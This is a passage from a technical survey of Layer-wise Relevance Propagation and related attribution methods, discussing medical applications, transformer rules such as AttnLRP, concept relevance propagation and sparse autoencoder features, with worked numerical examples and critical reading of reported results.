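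Their main argument against expert selection is that it prevents discovery, because a model cannot reveal a connection with a measurement left out of its inputs. This is surely right, and it is a drawback of keeping a model small enough to discuss. But a high attribution is only a first hint of a discovery. One of the features that most lowered the predicted risk, a type of drain, occurred just 95 times. Among 10,000 features, a few rare ones will look important by chance, so researchers would need to check each candidate on new patients.

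### Cancer prognosis and treatment

Keyl and colleagues made discovery one of their aims. Their data covered 15,726 patients with 38 types of cancer, and the markers included laboratory results, earlier illnesses, treatments, mutations and body measurements from CT scans. The network had a single hidden layer, so objections to DTD based on depth are weak here. The researchers, who included Montavon and Müller, two of the people who helped develop DTD, used LRP-γ with γ = 0.01. This is close to LRP-0 and allows markers to count for or against a poor outcome.

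The network correctly predicted which of two patients would survive longer about 76 percent of the time. Averaged over cancer types, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a simpler model with ten automatically selected variables. The simpler model was also linear, so the number of variables may explain only part of the gap.

Many values were missing, because hospitals do not order every test for every patient. Body measurements from CT scans, for example, were available for only 5,395 patients. The study turned each marker with missing values into two inputs, x and 1 − x, and set both to zero when the value was missing. Unlike the w² rule, the chosen rule gives no relevance to an input of zero, so a test that a patient never had could not appear in the explanation.

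Keyl and colleagues checked their explanations against 3,288 lung cancer patients from another database. The markers had similar effects in both groups, with a correlation of 0.9, but the second database supplied only 18 variables, so the check left most of the 350 markers untested. The explanations also agreed with conventional survival statistics. This suggests that they reflect patterns in the data, but it does not directly test whether they accurately describe the network.

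Some results were strange, such as gastritis and heart failure appearing to improve a patient's outlook. For gastritis, Keyl and colleagues suggest that doctors may record the diagnosis mainly when nothing more urgent is wrong. The attribution may therefore describe the network correctly but be useless as medical advice.

In *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, Yang, Tresp and colleagues explained the outputs of a network that predicts whether doctors will give a breast cancer patient antihormone therapy or chemotherapy. The network received 199 fixed features per patient and 189 more for each clinical event, so a patient with three events had 766 input features. Its accuracy was 76.2 percent on 150 test patients.

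They first tested LRP on an artificial task with a known answer. A network had to detect whether a sequence of up to 32 handwritten digits (up to 25,088 pixels) contained a zero. When they added up the relevance of each digit's pixels, the zeros ranked above the other digits almost every time (AUROC 0.987). This is good evidence that LRP can locate the right inputs among thousands, at least in a simple task.

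With the patient data, explanations became much harder to understand when four numerical features, such as age, were used alongside binary ones, even after normalisation. This problem had little to do with the number of features. Yang and colleagues solved it by sorting the numerical values into groups.

They judged the final explanations by their agreement with medical knowledge, which leaves room for generous interpretation. For example, complete remission of metastases ranked second among the event features that favoured chemotherapy. They interpreted this feature as a hint of progressing cancer, although remission is normally good news.

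### Brain scans and the skull

When Tinauer and colleagues trained networks on complete scans, DTD assigned the highest relevance to the scalp and skull. Removing the skull from the scans shifted the highest relevance to the brain's outer edge, where the removal may have created artificial borders. Neither problem could have been found from a list of hand-picked brain measurements.

The heat maps alone do not prove that the networks used the scalp, because the z+ rule favours bright inputs and fat in the scalp is bright on this type of scan. A more direct test would be to change the scalp in the images and check whether the predictions change. The accuracy figures give some indirect evidence that the networks used the scalp. For scans that the researchers had not aligned to a standard brain, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and healthy people) rose from 71.3 percent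 to 77.7 percent when the skull was removed from the images, and to 80.7 percent with the special training.

The best network reached 86.2 percent. A simple statistical model that used only three volumes (the whole brain, its grey matter and its fluid-filled ventricles) reached 82.0 percent, and the results varied by several percentage points between test rounds. Unlike in the intensive care study, then, using ten million features had little clear advantage over using three well-chosen ones.

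Other groups have made similar maps with LRP, including Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*. These maps are difficult to check because there is no ground truth for them, as *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* notes. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, proposed comparing heat maps with the brain regions that a large meta-analysis links to the disease. This comparison can show whether a map is medically plausible, but if a network relies on the skull, a faithful map of it should match those regions poorly.

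### Reading a million voxels

People can read a heat map of a million voxels because neighbouring voxels form recognisable regions. A radiologist sees thousands of values as one bright patch beside the ventricles. If the voxels were shuffled, the same values would be unreadable. A table of a thousand clinical features is more like the shuffled image, because its rows have no natural order and the reader has to interpret each feature name separately.

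Grouping features can give a table some of the structure that an image already has. Yang and colleagues added up relevance by type of event, which reduced hundreds of features to six rows. Past metastases scored 3.657 for chemotherapy and −1.192 for antihormone therapy, in line with medical guidelines. But positive and negative relevances can cancel within a group, so a total near zero may hide strong evidence on both sides. A group can also seem more important because it has more features. Keyl and colleagues used 71 laboratory results and five vital signs, so if every feature had the same relevance, the laboratory results would seem 14 times as important.

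Averaging relevance over many samples is another way to shorten the list of features. *The hemodynamic response function as a type 2 diabetes biomarker* fitted DTD heat maps to a standard brain and averaged them to find the most important regions. *Molecular Insights from Conformational Ensembles via Machine Learning* also averaged relevance over all training samples to rank the features of simulated molecules. An average can hide a feature that is decisive for only a few patients. Keyl and colleagues therefore averaged the relevance of each earlier illness over only the patients who had it.

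Grouping the relevances after the calculation is usually better than merging the features beforehand. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) describes work on predicting complications after heart surgery with six clinicians, who averaged 17.5 years of experience. Some features that summarised a signal over time were harder to interpret than the original signal, so a model with fewer inputs is not always easier to understand.

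## Learned and automatically discovered features

The summary features that clinicians disliked in the heart surgery study at least had known formulas. A learned feature's formula may involve thousands of weights, and what it measures may have no name.

The patient with symptom ratings x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 shows what happens to the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder, a model that turns raw inputs into new features, replaces the ratings with

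u₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3 and u₂ = x₁ − x₂ = −1.

In terms of these features, the hidden neurons are h₁ = 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ = 4 and h₂ = u₁ + 2u₂ = 1, so the output is still 5. LRP-0 gives u₁ a relevance of 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 and u₂ a relevance of −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, which add up to the output. A nurse might understand these shares, because u₁ is the total severity and u₂ is the difference between the symptoms. The features from an encoder with 300 inputs and several layers don't have such simple descriptions.

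If the encoder is available, we can propagate relevance back through it to the original inputs. Since u₁ is 1 + 2, its relevance of 7.5 splits into 2.5 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. Since u₂ is 1 − 2, its relevance of −2.5 splits into 2.5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂. The totals are (5, 0), the same as without the encoder. The learned features are then another hidden layer, which nobody has to interpret.

Some rules do not reproduce their original attributions when relevance is passed back through the encoder. The w² rule gives 3.8 to u₁ and 1.2 to u₂, and applying it again in the encoder gives each symptom 2.5, instead of the original 4.1 and 0.9. The z+ rule does not apply to u₂, because u₂ is negative. If the encoder is missing, or relevance cannot pass through it, the output can be attributed only to the mixtures and not to the symptoms.

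### Embeddings, autoencoders and missing encoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token an embedding. Summing the relevances of an embedding's numbers gives one share for the token. The same sum works for the event vectors in EffiCare. But the sum does not show which meaning of the word affected the output. In a doctor's note, "discharge" could have a high relevance because the patient is going home or because a wound is leaking.

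An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code. Engineers use autoencoders to detect anomalies, because a network trained on normal cases rebuilds unusual ones badly. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* explains the reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x̂. The root point is a perfect reconstruction, where the slope of the squared error is zero, so a first-order expansion would assign no relevance. The second-order term gives output i a relevance of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²/m, where m is the number of features. The z+ rule then passes relevance back through the network, with the w² rule used in the first layer. Nobody has to label the features in the code.

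The method did well on database logs with 21 embedded features. The researchers corrupted one feature in each of 100 normal records and checked whether the explanation ranked it near the top. Looking for the worst-reconstructed feature worked when the corrupted value was zero or random, but did poorly when they chose the corruption so that the errors appeared in other features. LRP and SHAP handled all three kinds of corruption, and LRP was three to four orders of magnitude faster.

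LRP's results on photographs of damaged objects were mixed. With absolute instead of squared errors, its average precision in locating the damage was 0.328, compared with 0.298 for the plain reconstruction error, but it did better on only five of the ten types of damage. A possible weakness is that the method treats the original input as a constant. Changing an input feature changes the error both directly and through the reconstruction, but the method accounts only for the change through the reconstruction.

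Relevance is harder to trace through features computed outside the network. A hospital might buy embeddings of its doctors' notes from a company that keeps its encoder private. DTD could then give the relevance of a whole note but not of its sentences. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises*, works back through the record of operations that software keeps for calculating gradients. Even DynamicLRP cannot get past a step missing from that record, such as a request to another company's server. The hospital could still delete one sentence at a time and request a new embedding, but this is slower.

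### Why transformers need other rules

Transformers use attention to combine information from different tokens. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares queries with keys to obtain scores, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV,

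where d is the length of a key. The ReLU derivation assumes fixed weights and a root at which the neuron's output is zero. Attention weights depend on the input, and softmax never outputs zero. Even if all N scores are zero, each weight is 1/N.

Early work avoided part of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used relevance only to rank the parts of an attention layer, so it stopped propagating relevance before reaching the inputs. A later method, CP-LRP, treated the attention weights as constants and passed relevance only through the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of CP-LRP also left out the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of a transformer.

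In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for all these steps within the DTD framework. Their rule for a product gives each factor an equal share. In the earlier example of x₁x₂ at (3, 2), gradient × input gives each factor 6, so the total is 12, twice the output. The equal-share rule gives each factor 3, which is also its Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

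For softmax, score zᵢ receives

zᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ),

where sᵢ is the attention weight it produces and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and only the first weight has relevance, equal to 1. Then the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. A hidden bias term absorbs the other 0.76, so conservation holds only if one counts that term.

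Layer normalisation needs a different reference point, because expanding it at the actual activations would leave almost all the relevance in the bias. Achtibat and colleagues expand it at zero and leave out the bias, which passes the relevance through unchanged. This justifies the common practice of treating the variance as a constant, but the derivation is rather flexible. It expands softmax at the actual input rather than at a root, and it treats the bias differently from one step to the next. Sixt and Landgraf's complaint that DTD leaves too many choices open applies here too, so the evidence for AttnLRP has to come from tests.

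### How faithful the transformer rules are

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image patches in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most. The first three columns of the table show the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area means a better ranking. The last column shows how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer to a question about a text.

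| Method | Film reviews (LLaMA 2-7b) | Wikipedia (LLaMA 2-7b) | Photographs (ViT-B-16) | Questions (Mixtral 8x7b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 | 0.68 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 | 0.96 |

Not all of AttnLRP's clear lead comes from its attention rules. For photographs, it used LRP-γ in the linear layers, and CP-LRP reached 6.06 when it also used LRP-γ there. A method that combines gradients with attention weights came fairly close on Wikipedia (9.79) and on the questions (0.91).

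*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved that the shares AttnLRP assigns to inputs can depend on the order of multiplication. Take x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, splitting the output of 24 equally at each step gives (6, 6, 12). If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, the shares are (12, 6, 6). In two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, the attributions correlated at only 0.79. Those networks had no softmax. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order, so the same test is impossible.

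You et al. also compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. For the language model BERT on short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. The researchers blame the softmax rule for this difference. On longer reviews, the two methods' correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

AttnLRP's low agreement with leave-one-out is better evidence that the methods measure different things than that AttnLRP is wrong. When You and colleagues removed words from the longer reviews in order of importance, leave-one-out scored only 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. Long reviews often repeat the same point, so removing one word may change the output little even if the model relies on that word.

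Another objection is that earlier LRP methods gave no relevance to the extra information a transformer needs about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) treat each input as a token paired with its position. If the model adds a position vector P to an embedding E, their rule splits the relevance of each dimension between P and E in proportion to their values. They also derive rules for models that encode position inside the attention layers.

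This raised one faithfulness score from 0.365 to 0.377 when LLaMA 3-8B answered multiple-choice questions. On photographs, the method identified unimportant patches better than AttnLRP but did worse in half the comparisons that removed the most important patches first. Attributing relevance to positions alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, which Bakish and colleagues take as a sign that position matters. It may also mean that the test is not very sensitive, since this explanation ignores all the relevance of the word embeddings and still scored almost as well as the full method.

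The final score for a token is the sum of only the positive relevances of its dimensions. If two dimensions have relevances of 3 and −2, the token gets 3 instead of 1. The scores still rank the tokens, but they no longer add up to the model's output.

### Concept relevance propagation

Because LRP also gives relevance to hidden neurons, it can explain a prediction with features that the network discovered during training.

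*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen part of the network. In the network with two symptoms, the z+ relevance is (2, 2) through h₁ and (1, 0) through h₂, which add up to the usual (3, 2). In an image network, the same method gives each channel (the output of one filter across the image) its own heatmap.

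The heatmap shows where in the image a channel responded, but not what it responded to. To interpret the channel, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it received the most relevance and mask everything except the regions relevant to it. They prefer relevance to activation because a channel can respond strongly to an image without affecting the prediction. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, they named the important channels "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", and acknowledged that the names were subjective.

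In a user study, participants used explanations to decide whether an image classifier relied on a black border around the picture. With concept explanations, they recognised 89.1 percent of the cases in which it did and 72.6 percent of those in which it did not. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, they recognised 74.9 and 52.6 percent, and with integrated gradients they did little better than guessing. Participants nevertheless rated the concept explanations as the least clear, and those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident. The result is encouraging, but the participants knew which flaw to look for, and noticing an unexpected one would be harder.

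Channels do not always have a single meaning. One filter helped the network recognise safes by responding to the white lettering of a watermark, but it also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiderwebs. Removing the filter as a watermark detector could damage predictions that legitimately depend on it.

Other channels look alike but play different roles. Several responded to buttons, but for "remote control" the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. The pattern was nearly reversed for "laptop". These explanations depend on the class because they allow negative relevance, unlike explanations that use the z+ rule in every layer.

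### Relevance-guided subspaces

A concept may be spread over many neurons, in which case looking at them one by one will miss it. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for combinations of neurons instead. They insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations to new axes and back again, so the predictions stay the same. If a is the list of activations, c the list of relevances divided by activations, and U the axes of one group, the group's relevance is

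R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc).

The relevances of all the groups add up to the original total. For the two ratings, with a = (1, 2) and c = (5, 0), the axes along the sum and the difference have relevances of 7.5 and −2.5, the same shares that u₁ and u₂ received.

One of their methods, PRCA, chooses the axes that receive the most relevance on average. For this patient alone, the best axis points along (0.85, 0.53) and has a relevance of 8.09, while the other has −3.09. The best feature can have more relevance than the whole output because the other feature's relevance is negative. Since PRCA selects features for high relevance, a high value is not evidence that the feature is meaningful.

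Another method, DRSA, divides the activations into several groups that are relevant to different images or parts of images. For the class "basketball", four groups highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. People named the groups by looking at the heatmaps, and Chormai and colleagues chose the number of groups in advance.

The groups were tested by removing image patches according to all four heatmaps at once and measuring how quickly the network's output fell, with lower values meaning a faster fall. In one VGG-16 network, the undivided explanation scored 5.97 and DRSA scored 2.81. A random division scored 4.07, so more than half of the improvement came from dividing the explanation at all. Groups score better when they highlight different places, so the test would not show whether a group had mixed the colour of the ball with its texture, which occupy the same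 pixels.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to discover features in language models. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a sparse one produces a code much longer than its input, but training keeps most of the code at zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the two steps as

z = f(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d),

where h is a list of activations from the language model, z the code and ĥ the reconstruction. Each number in z is a candidate feature. Researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most, or by changing it and observing what the model does. *Position* (2025), an introduction to these methods, distinguishes a feature, which is one number in the code, from a concept, which is a description in words. Attribution gives relevance to the feature, while the reader sees the description.

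Models can have a great many learned features. The autoencoders in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) have 82,944, of which at most 64 are active for any token. Even with so few active per token, the total grows large over a whole text and several layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), between about 10,700 and 31,100 features received some attribution in each example. These features, which have no names at first, far outnumber the hospital system's 792 input features.

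Relevance can reduce this number. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP to find circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. The standard method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its activation for a slightly different text and measures the effect on the output. This is reliable but slow because every component needs its own run. A faster method estimates the effect from the gradient, and RelP replaces that gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

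They tested this on sentences where a model has to identify who received an object. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for RelP's. The gain was smaller in Qwen2-7B, one of the two largest models they tested, where the correlation rose from 0.471 to 0.622. For the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, the gradient estimates were slightly better.

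Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then applied RelP to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to explain how it matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This is good evidence that discovered features can give a shorter explanation than neurons do. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

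The explanation must also include the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If an autoencoder rebuilt the hidden neurons (4, 1) in the symptom example as (3.5, 1), its features would account for 4.5 of the output and the error for the other 0.5. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the share of variance missing from the reconstruction ranged from 6 percent in the first layer to 53 percent in a later one. The error's share of the relevance may differ, but the error clearly matters. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the errors from the main stream of activations that connects the layers, the model's performance collapsed, so the short circuit worked only with errors that nobody could interpret.

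### Whether labels make an attribution easier to understand

A heatmap over a bird's head does not show whether the network used its colour or its shape, whereas a discovered feature, such as a channel for red spots, gives at least a strong hint. The study with the black borders suggests that such hints help people find faults. Discovered features can also reveal something no expert thought to list.

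The objection is that the difficulty moves from the attribution to the feature labels. A label such as "infection" is a person's or a program's guess from a few examples, even though a relevance of 2 for "infection" looks easier to read than 2 for feature 40,117. A doctor who sees only the label cannot tell whether the guess is wrong, or whether the examples that activate the feature most strongly are unlike the patient.

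Changing a feature tests its label better than collecting more examples does. In AttnLRP's demonstration, the language model Phi-1.5 completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". One neuron with high relevance responded mainly to texts about cold. Switching it off and strongly activating a neuron associated with sweets made the model place the bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons influence the topic as their labels suggest, but one example does not show how often such labels are right. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, promotes the same approach for labelling sparse autoencoder features.

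Researchers can also check a feature's label against the original input. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), which studies language models in clinical neuroscience, first attributes the output to sparse autoencoder features and then passes the result back through the encoder to the tokens. If the relevance of a feature labelled "infection" traced back to the words "no sign of infection", a doctor could see the mistake. If a feature depended a little on every word in the note, the result would be a long list of small scores, which would not be enough to check the label.
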